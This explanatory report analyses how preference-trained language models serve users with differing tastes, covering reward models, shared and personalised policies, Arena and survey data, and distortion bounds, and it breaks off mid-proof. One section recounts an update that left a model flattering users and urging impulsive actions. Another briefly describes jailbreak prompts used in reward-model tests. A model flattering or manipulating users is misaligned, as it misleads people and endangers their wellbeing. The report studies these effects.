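# Personalisation and global performance when one preference-trained language model serves many users

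## What does it mean for one preference-trained model to serve many users?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. To turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT, a company trains it further on human preferences. People pick the better answer from each pair, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

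The people who choose between responses during preference training are a small sample of the people who use the model. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to DoNews's *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). In spring 2025, when it had 500 million, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference."

Personalisation means fitting the answers to the person who asks. Researchers disagree about whether it makes a system worse for its users as a whole, and much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the phrases "one model" and "global performance". Both are easier to define once the training is clear.

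### How preference training works

Researchers describe the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response y a probability for a given prompt x, written π(y | x). Preference training starts from a policy that can already follow instructions because the developer has fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the next steps, which are to collect comparisons, train a reward model and then optimise the policy.

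For the comparisons, the model writes two or more responses to the same prompt and an annotator marks the one they prefer. This works because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write a rule for what makes it good. But a comparison doesn't record how much the annotator preferred the chosen response.

The reward model is a second model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r(x, y). The developer fits it so that its scores reproduce the annotators' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

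P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. These scores are a convenience of the method, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward of this kind is not the same thing as human values.

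In the last step the developer trains the policy to write responses that score well, and subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this step:

maximise (average score) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes, and it is zero when the two are the same. Suppose the reference model assigns each of two answers a probability of 50%. A policy that assigns them 75% and 25% has a KL divergence of about 0.13 from the reference model, and a policy that assigns them 90% and 10% has about 0.37. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

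The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and enough optimisation against it will produce outputs that it wrongly scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, reports that models trained without the penalty often learn to produce nonsensical text.

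The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^( r(x, y) / β )

Training therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When β is small, a modest gap in score moves almost all the probability to one response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an error in combining people's judgements can look minor in the reward model but become large in the policy.

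A 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues popularised the modern form of learning from human comparisons. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger models that had not been trained this way.

Developers no longer go through the three steps just once. They keep updating the comparisons, the test prompts and the reward models, and many skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Since the exact form above ties each reward function to one best policy, a developer can rearrange the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and the KL penalty, so it relies on the same assumptions about people.

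The "preferences" don't always come from people. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model uses a written list of principles to compare responses. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO stage of OLMo 3, an open model, includes 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the "preferred" response and a much smaller model wrote the "rejected" one. These labels follow the developers' rule that the larger model's answer counts as better, rather than anyone's taste.

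### Where the user drops out of the data

In a hypothetical case, four annotators see the prompt "What is inflation?" and two correct answers, one two sentences long and the other a page long with a worked example.

| Annotator | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | short answer | long answer |
| Ben | short answer | long answer |
| Chloe | short answer | long answer |
| Dev | long answer | short answer |

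Standard preference training discards the identity of the user who made each choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, write the full record as (x, y₁, y₂, u), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and u is the user. Ordinary training uses only (x, y₁, y₂). Dropping u amounts to assuming that every user has the same probability of preferring y₁ to y₂, which they call preference uniformity.

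They also prove that, under that assumption, a reward model with no other constraints predicts a probability for each pair equal to the share of votes. Here three in four votes favour the short answer, so its score must exceed the long one's by about 1.1, the gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula gives 75%. If the reference model was indifferent between the two answers and β is 1, the best policy gives the short answer 75% of the time. If β is 0.5, it does so 90% of the time, and Dev, who wanted the long answer, gets it one time in ten. These figures are the same whether Dev mildly preferred the long answer or could not follow the short one.

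Four people who are all undecided, and who each pick the short answer three times out of four, would produce the same 75%, the same reward model and the same policy. But nobody in this group has a steady preference that a shared answer could violate, whereas in the group with Dev, any shared answer is wrong for somebody. If the votes don't record who cast them, a developer can't tell which group they came from by collecting more votes on the same pair. Casper and colleagues cite a general proof that a mixture of different reward functions cannot be recovered from two-way choices alone, without further context.

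Disagreement on this scale is ordinary. In three of the early projects, from 2020 to 2022, annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time, by Casper and colleagues' count. Some of the remainder is surely carelessness, and some is people wanting different things. The standard method treats all of it as noise around one true reward. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, object that fitting one reward to people who differ is already a way of combining their preferences, and a rather opaque one. (It tends to favour the majority.)

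Li and colleagues accept that the uniformity assumption may be reasonable for factual accuracy and safety, where the aim is to find what people have in common, but they think it is a poor assumption for the style of an answer.

### Shared, conditioned and individual policies

A shared policy, written π(y | x) in the formulas above, is a single policy that receives no information about who is asking, so the probability of each answer to a given question is the same for every user. Ana and Dev may well get different answers to the same question, but only because the model draws its answers at random.

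A conditioned policy, written π(y | x, u), is one set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that also receives information about the user, so its answers can differ between users. That information can be a sentence the user typed into a settings page, as with ChatGPT's custom instructions, or something the system learned from past choices. Li and colleagues train a small "user model" alongside the language model. It turns a user's identity, and any description the user has supplied, into a set of numbers that the language model receives with the prompt. A new user with no history or description gets a generic set, so for that user the model acts as a shared policy and its answers aren't personalised.

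An individual policy is one trained or fine-tuned for a single user. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with both individual and shared policies. Each user's device starts from a common policy and trains its own copy on that user's feedback, which never leaves the device. The device sends only its weight changes to a central server, which averages them with those from other devices to produce a new common policy. The copies on the devices are individual policies, at least until the next round overwrites them, and the common policy is shared. Users can keep some locally tuned weights to preserve more of their own adaptation.

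So one model need not give every user the same answer. No shared policy can reliably give Ana the short answer and Dev the long one, but a conditioned policy can do so with a single set of weights if it has the right information about both of them. The argument that a single model cannot please people who disagree therefore applies to shared policies. To cover conditioned policies, it needs a further premise, such as that the information is missing or that the model uses it badly.

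A model with wrong information about its users can match the preferences of the whole population while serving each group badly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size and two possible answers to a question. One group prefers answer A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that mistakes each group for the other gives A to the first group 20% of the time and to the second 80% of the time. Over the whole population it gives A half the time, which matches the population's overall preference. Comparing totals would miss the error, so a claim that a system serves its users well has to rest on measurements of particular users or groups.

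### What "global performance" can mean

Global performance is how well a system does across all its users, and researchers measure at least three different things under that heading.

One is the average common reward. The common reward is the part of the training reward that developers mean to hold for everybody, such as fluency or correctness. Fan and colleagues write the reward for user k as a sum, R_k = R_k⁰ + λH_k. Here R_k⁰ is what they call the intrinsic reward, H_k is that user's own approval or disapproval, and λ is a weight that sets how much the approval counts. Averaging the intrinsic part alone over all users gives the average common reward. (The system's training objective averages the whole sum, so a high value there could come from either part.)

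Average user satisfaction, by contrast, is how much each user likes the answers they get, by their own standards, averaged over users. In the inflation example, both answers are correct, so a common reward that scores only correctness is the same whichever one Dev receives, but Dev's satisfaction depends on which one it is.

In a third sense, global performance means general ability and safety. Developers measure these with fixed tests of things like mathematics, coding and the handling of dangerous requests, rather than with the training reward or users' judgements. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) looks for a "personalization tax" in this sense. It adapts reward models to individual users, then compares their results on Reward Bench, a standard test set for reward models, with those of the model before adaptation.

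These measures can give conflicting results in a real product, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the training had included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Results on the company's standard tests, including mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

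The updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which OpenAI considered a safety concern, particularly for users' mental health. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It said the combined changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In this report's terms, short-run user satisfaction looked good and measured ability held up, but safety got worse, and the signal closest to a common reward had less influence on the result.

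The case is limited evidence. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no reward figures. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the damage the thumbs signal did. OpenAI also pooled the clicks and changed the default for everyone, including users who would never have rewarded flattery, so this was not personalisation. Even the good result on satisfaction depended on timing, since OpenAI later concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

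The dispute over personalisation reduces to two questions. The first is how much worse off individual users are with a shared policy than with one that takes account of them. The second is how much adapting to individuals lowers average common reward, average user satisfaction, or general ability and safety.

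## How much do users lose when everyone gets the same answer?

Even if a developer already knows exactly what each user prefers, users can still lose out when they must all get the same answer. In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out the size of this loss. They were training agents, language models that plan a task and use tools to carry it out, for jobs like shopping and travel planning. One of their examples is a request to plan a day in Tokyo, where one user wants museums and another wants anime.

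### The loss when preferences are known

Take one prompt and two responses. For each user, let z be the probability that this user prefers response 1 to response 2, and let E[·] stand for the average over all users. If everyone must get the same response, the best the developer can do is choose the more popular one. The share of users who then get the response they prefer is

shared choice: max( E[z], 1 − E[z] )

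If the developer can choose separately for each user, the share is

user-aware choice: E[ max(z, 1 − z) ]

Both are measures of average user satisfaction, and the user-aware choice never does worse. The proof takes two lines:

1. For every user, max(z, 1 − z) is at least z and also at least 1 − z.
2. Averaging over users, E[max(z, 1 − z)] is at least E[z] and at least 1 − E[z], so it is at least the larger of the two.

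A shared policy that picks randomly between the two responses can't beat the shared choice either, because its result lies between E[z] and 1 − E[z].

How much users lose depends on how their preferences are spread:

| Ten users | Shared choice | User-aware choice | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| six with z = 0.9, four with z = 0.1 | 58% | 90% | 32 points |
| all ten with z = 0.8 | 80% | 80% | none |
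| five with z = 0.95, five with z = 0.65 | 80% | 80% | none |

In the first row, E[z] is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the shared choice is response 1, which satisfies users 58% of the time on average. The user-aware choice gives response 1 to the six users who usually prefer it and response 2 to the other four, so each user is satisfied 90% of the time. In the second row, all users lean the same way, so the user-aware choice is the same as the shared one.

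Zhang, Li and colleagues write the gain from user-aware choice as E|z − ½| − |E[z] − ½|. When response 1 is the shared choice, a user with z above ½ loses nothing, and a user with z below ½ loses 1 − 2z. In the first row, four of the ten users lose 0.8 each, so the average loss across all ten is 32 points. The loss falls entirely on minority users, meaning people whose preferences the majority's vote predicts worse than chance. They are satisfied only 10% of the time, compared with an average of 58% across all users.

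Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the gain is typically positive when preferences differ and grows with the amount of disagreement. The third row is an exception. Its ten users differ a good deal in how reliably they prefer response 1, but they all prefer it, so they lose nothing by sharing an answer. Users lose only when they have different favourites. With two responses, the loss is at most 50 points, which happens when two equal groups are each certain of opposite choices. With more responses, it can be larger. If ten users each have a different favourite among ten responses, a shared answer gives only one of them their favourite.

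The theorem does not account for the difficulty of learning z. Suppose that in the first row the system puts each user in the wrong camp with probability e. Satisfaction is then 0.9 − 0.8e, which falls to the shared level of 58% when e reaches 0.4. This break-even error rate equals the minority's share of the users, so personalisation has less room for error when the majority is larger. If only one user in ten belonged to the minority, the system would have to place more than 90% of users correctly to do better than the shared answer.

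The theorem also leaves out other people. If a user prefers a response that misleads them or helps them harm somebody else, the formula counts that user as satisfied. Like a vote, it also doesn't measure how much the choice matters to the user.

### How steady one person's choices are

To apply the formulas to real users, a researcher needs to know z, and one vote says very little about it.

One way to find out is to ask the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten people repeat their choices after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

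These figures give a rough idea of z. If a person picks response 1 with probability z on both days, independently, the two choices match with probability z² + (1 − z)². A match rate of 73.9% then corresponds to a person who picks their favourite about 85% of the time, and 58.6% corresponds to about 71%. (This treats all the pairs as alike and ignores ties, and ten people are a very small sample.)

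Unsteady preferences reduce the loss from sharing. If the six users in the example had z = 0.71 and the four had z = 0.29, the shared choice would satisfy about 54% and the user-aware choice 71%. The loss would be 17 points, about half the earlier figure. So any study that counts every difference between people as a difference of taste will overstate how much users lose.

Some disagreement rates are an even looser measure of what users lose. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), 1,095 participants rated responses on five-point scales, and people who rated the same response differed in 85.3% of cases. But this rate counts a 4 and a 5 as a difference, and two people who both like a response lose nothing when both get it.

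### Rankings from individual Chatbot Arena users

Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two language models and votes for the better one. Its operators combine the votes into a public ranking. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, April 2026) examines how well this kind of ranking fits individual voters. It computes a separate ranking of the models for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383 in a public dataset, who had voted at least 25 times.

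They computed the rankings with both the Bradley–Terry formula and Elo, a chess system that starts every player on the same rating and moves some points from the loser to the winner after each game. They then compared each user's ranking with the aggregate by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites.

| | Bradley–Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
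| Mean correlation with the aggregate | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Range across users | −0.55 to 0.75 | −0.32 to 0.90 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 9.6% | 42.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues infer from the Bradley–Terry column that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the aggregate, and that a single leaderboard misleads these users. They think Elo ratings average out individual differences in taste.

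Much of the difference is probably noise. The dataset covers 20 models, or 190 possible pairs, and the average user asked 59 distinct questions. At one vote per question, that user never compared most pairs and saw each model about six times. Bradley–Terry estimates are unreliable with so little data. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that when one model wins every comparison with another, the unconstrained estimate of the gap between them is infinite. A model that wins its only two comparisons by luck can top a user's ranking. Under Elo, by contrast, one vote can move a rating by at most 32 points.

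The gap between the two columns also suggests that the true agreement is higher than 0.43. Both columns come from the same votes, so a change in users' tastes can't explain the gap. Smoothing doesn't easily explain the higher Elo figure either. Each user's Elo ratings start out equal, not in the aggregate order, so any agreement with the aggregate has to come from that user's own votes. Noise could explain the gap, because it usually pulls a correlation towards zero.

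The study tests the correlations against zero. It would be more useful to compare them with those of simulated users who all share the aggregate ranking and cast as few votes as the real users. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the shortfall from 1 reflects differences in taste rather than the small number of votes. These 115 people are also the site's heavy users. Aiyer and Shao note that in an Arena dataset from January 2024, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

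Users may rank models differently because they asked different questions, so even a perfectly measured difference in rankings wouldn't show a loss from shared answers. A programmer and a novelist may favour different models because one is better at code and the other at fiction. A shared policy can serve both, since its answers depend on the prompt. Gârbacea and colleagues found that the topics and writing style of a user's prompts help to predict that user's ranking. Compared with guessing the average, using these features cut the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. However, the researchers tested only 18 users and chose the prediction model's design by its results on the same 18, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

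A larger set of Arena votes suggests that some of the disagreement is real. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models and found that most of the decisive votes cancel out, because a vote for one model over another is usually matched by a vote the other way. When they fitted one ranking per language, the models separated far more sharply than when they grouped the votes at random or by task, which would not happen if the disagreement were pure noise.

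They also report that five rankings together cover 96% of the votes, against 21% for a single ranking. This sounds more impressive than it is. A vote counts as covered if any one of the five predicts it well, and a confident ranking paired with its exact reverse would cover nearly every decisive vote. The data also don't identify the voters. And language, like topic, is visible in the prompt, so a shared policy can already take it into account. (Some of the effect may also be ability, since a model can be good in English and poor in Arabic.)

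### Different people, the same prompt

Measuring how much users lose from a shared answer requires several people to judge the same responses to the same prompt. Two large datasets come closer to this than the Arena votes do.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. In each conversation, the person wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers asked for three types of conversation: about anything, about the person's values, and about something controversial in their community.

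Most people wrote their own prompts, so PRISM has few exact repeats, but the researchers found clusters of people who had asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

Kirk and colleagues also estimated how well any single model could do if each American participant saw the most popular model's response beside responses from three other models. Participants would choose the popular model's response at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they picked at random. So the model is a real favourite, but participants would still choose another model's response more than half the time. That doesn't mean that more than half of the users lose much, because some would have liked the favourite almost as well and some would choose differently on another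 day.

For Meta's Community Alignment project, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. One response was the default answer from Llama 3.3, an open Meta model. The researchers chose the other three to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced. For most prompts, the scale ran either from traditional to secular values or from security to self-expression.

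People picked the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. A shared policy that always gave the default would have matched 61% of American choices, and a perfect user-aware policy could match at most 100%, so on these prompts and responses Americans lost at most 39 percentage points from getting the default, and Indians at most 65. The true losses are smaller, because some of the mismatches come from people choosing inconsistently and because another response may have been more popular than the default on some prompts. Translation may also partly explain the low Indian figure, since half of the Indian participants read the responses in Hindi.

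The survey's best-known result is that the English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of people's preferences. The researchers scored each person on the two scales but left out every choice of the default answer, because the default usually sat at the secular or self-expressive end and would have skewed the scores. This correction is sensible, but it removes the choices in which people were happiest with what a model normally writes. It also leaves the average American with only five or six scored choices across both scales. People who picked at random would look varied on so few choices, so the 41% has the same weakness as the Arena rankings.

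With the default answers excluded, preferences varied widely within each country and looked similar across countries. A policy conditioned only on a user's country would therefore have had little information about that user's preferences on these value scales.

The second part of the project is a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas each prompt in PRISM and in an earlier, widely used dataset from Anthropic has a single annotator. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM.

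Zhang, Milli and colleagues also changed how the responses were produced. Developers normally sample several answers independently, and these tend to be similar. When models gave four answers to the survey's prompts this way, in 60% to 80% of cases none of the four was traditional, or none stressed security. For the dataset, the researchers instead asked the model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values".

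The responses a study offers affect how much disagreement it can find. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one user may want comfort that draws on their faith and another may want a secular reply. If every response is secular, the religious user picks the least bad one and the data show no conflict. A study that samples a model's usual responses can therefore miss a loss, while one that selects responses for their differences can make people seem more divided than they would be over the usual ones.

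### Which prompts divide people

People mostly agree about the basic qualities of an answer. Before the conversations began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Participants agreed much less about creativity, diversity and values. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect the user's own values averaged 54 and spread widely on both sides.

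This suggests that when a prompt has one checkable answer, such as a question about the capital of France, people should disagree very little about the content of the response. They may still disagree about its length and style, as Ana and Dev did over inflation.

Users probably disagree most about moral, political and religious questions. In PRISM, the model Zephyr 7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of this may reflect a shared dislike rather than a clash of values. Participants gave lower scores to responses with phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and lower scores still to outright refusals. A shared policy could fix that for everyone. But these features, together with others such as length and formatting, explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

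People can prefer different answers even when a prompt is uncontroversial. In the Community Alignment survey, they chose differently among acceptable answers to requests for productivity tips, help in talking to one's mother, and a funny wedding toast for a groom the speaker used to date. The researchers then used the survey to look for the uses with the most variation, and chose writing and editing, information gathering, recommendations, life advice, planning, and questions about the AI itself for the later dataset. The survey also included summaries, how-to questions and jokes, but these are not on that list.

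How much users of a real product lose depends on how many of their prompts are ones on which people disagree. Neither dataset can be used to estimate that number, because both groups of researchers sought out such prompts.

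## Does preference training find the best shared answer?

The formulas for the loss from sharing assumed that the developer already knew what users prefer and gave everyone the best available shared answer. In practice the developer has to find that answer by training on pooled comparisons. Training can produce a worse answer, even with unlimited data and even if the only goal is to satisfy users on average.

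Since votes don't record how much a choice matters, researchers assume that each user has a utility for each response, a number from 0 (useless to that user) to 1 (as good as it gets). The best shared answer is the one with the highest average utility. This is still average user satisfaction, but it now counts strength of preference. (It also assumes that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's, which nobody can check directly.)

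### A mild majority against a strong minority

Suppose two groups of users must share an answer.

| Group | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Minority | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all users | | 0.36 | 0.70 |

Most users slightly prefer A, but the rest find it useless. B averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, while A averages 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so B is a much better shared answer.

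Whether training finds B depends on how noisy people's choices are. Suppose each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities:

P(user picks A) = σ( β × (utility of A − utility of B) )

Here β is the sharpness of people's choices and is unrelated to the β that set the KL penalty. People often pick the response they like slightly less when β is small, but almost always pick their favourite when it is large, however small the gap.

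| | β = 5 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority users who pick A | 62% | 99% |
| Minority users who pick A | 0.7% | almost none |
| All users who pick A | 38% | 60% |
| Winner of the pooled vote | B | A |

The pooled figures are 0.6 × 0.622 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.376 and 0.6 × 0.993 = 0.596. The winner changes when β is about 16.

Noise helps because the majority's inconsistent choices reveal that its preference is weak. When choices have little noise, the majority chooses as consistently as the minority, so a developer who pools the votes will score A above B. If the KL penalty is also weak, nearly everyone gets A, and average utility is about half what it could have been. Answering each group separately would give an average utility of 0.76, so most of the loss in this case comes from picking the wrong shared answer.

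### Reward models rank responses by win rate

With only two responses, the pooled score is higher for the one most users prefer. For more than two, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to a mixed population ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is its win rate, the chance that a random user prefers it to a random alternative.

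Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response. Fitting the model means adjusting each score r(y) until no further change improves the predictions. At that point the model's predicted win rate for y matches the real one:

win rate of y = average over alternatives z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. DPO fits the same formula, so it produces the same ranking.

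Win rate and average utility rank responses the same way if users' departures from the average are random and equally spread for every response. The rankings can differ when one response matters far more to some users than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving it out spares the majority a small inconvenience but badly hurts the poorer students. Pooled training would still leave it out, whereas averaging utilities would include it. They add that averaging utilities can also be dangerous, since it gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

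Ranking by win rate also favours middling responses. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. (The utilities here are not limited to the range from 0 to 1.)

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
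| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but the highest win rate. If β is 1, it beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time. If people always chose the summary they preferred, it would beat each of the others two times out of three.

Pooled preference data can also omit which question each annotator was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one 4% of the time, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

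The proposed remedy was a reward model that gives each response a range of scores, which is wider where the labels conflict. Ranking responses by the bottom of the range cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. So a developer can detect some disagreement without knowing who or what caused it, and can then rank responses more cautiously.

### The winner depends on the alternatives

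A response's win rate depends on what annotators compared it with. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user choose among three responses with average utilities of 4.5, 5 and 4. If the third response makes up 2% of the responses annotators see, standard training correctly ranks the second highest. At 4%, it ranks the first highest instead. Collecting more comparisons in the same way wouldn't fix this.

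Language models make the problem worse because they produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of all the others. A developer can correct for this by giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, but must first decide which responses count as similar.

Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey. The survey asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated utilities separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, but the third option had the highest win rate, although it was no group's favourite. A moderate change in the mix of alternatives changed the winner.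 This is only an illustration, since the utilities come from a model and the options are not chatbot answers, but the disagreement among respondents is real.

Real reward models also can't set each response's score independently, because they use the same parameters to score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The model gets this unanimous comparison wrong because it fits the comparisons that affect its overall error most. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are.

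### How much satisfaction can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad the result can get. They compare the trained policy with the best shared policy that a developer could have chosen with full knowledge of everyone's utilities:

distortion = (best achievable average utility) ÷ (average utility of the trained policy), in the worst case over all populations

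A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population could get half the average utility it might have had. In the opening example with β = 50, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.36, or about 1.9.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities and contributes one comparison. They prove that no training method can then guarantee a distortion below

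(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. Standard training, in the simplest case with no KL limit, has a distortion no greater than the square of this bound. For large β its distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount.

| β | How often a user picks an ideal response over a useless one | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for standard training, no KL limit |
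|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible value. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the same formula, so the same results apply, and its top model could be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one.

### Why unlabelled comparisons hide the best answer

The unavoidable part comes from mixing comparisons from people whom the developer can't tell apart. Suppose there is a population like the one Gölz and colleagues use in their proof, with β equal to 5 and many possible responses. One response, S, has a utility of 1 for a fifth of users, who get nothing from any other response. The other four fifths get nothing from S and 0.1 from every other response. S therefore has an average utility of 0.20, and every other response has 0.08.

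In the pooled data, S looks no better than the other responses. Its fans pick it 99% of the time and everyone else picks it 38% of the time, so it wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, or about half, of its comparisons with any other response. All the other pairs are tied as well. The data would look the same if a different response were in S's place, so the developer can only guess which one is best. With many responses the guess is nearly always wrong, and users get 0.08 when they could have had 0.20, a ratio of 2.5, which is close to the bound for β = 5.

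If one user compared the same two answers many times, the results would show how strongly that user preferred one of them, since choosing it 62% of the time reflects a smaller gap in utility than choosing it 99% of the time. With enough labelled comparisons from each user, a developer could estimate everyone's utility gaps, average them and find the best answer, which would reduce distortion to 1.

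### When the policy must stay near the reference model

A limit on KL divergence can make standard training much worse. Take β = 5 and three responses:

| Group | Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose annotators nearly always compare a and b with c, which the reference model almost never writes. Both a and b lose heavily to c, but the few people who like b pick it almost every time. If 199 of every 200 comparisons for a and for b are against c, b wins 3.8% of its comparisons and a wins 3.6%, so b gets the higher score. The KL limit stops the policy from writing c often, so training moves the policy towards b. Users get 0.03 instead of the 0.19 they could have had.

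Using cases like this one, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. If certain responses tend to appear together in comparisons, the distortion has no upper limit. But the exponential result relies on comparisons between responses that are very different from those the reference model writes. In the standard recipe, the model being trained writes the responses that annotators compare. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses match the reference model's.

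### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, a training method from Google DeepMind, does reach the unavoidable bound. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, rather than to score each response. The developer then trains two policies against each other, each to write responses that people prefer to the other's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing. In voting theory the same solution is a maximal lottery, a random mix of options that no other mix beats on average.

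To prove its guarantee, let U be average utility, p the Nash policy, and p* the policy with the highest average utility under the same KL limit.

1. No allowed policy beats p more than half the time, so p wins at least half of its comparisons with p*.
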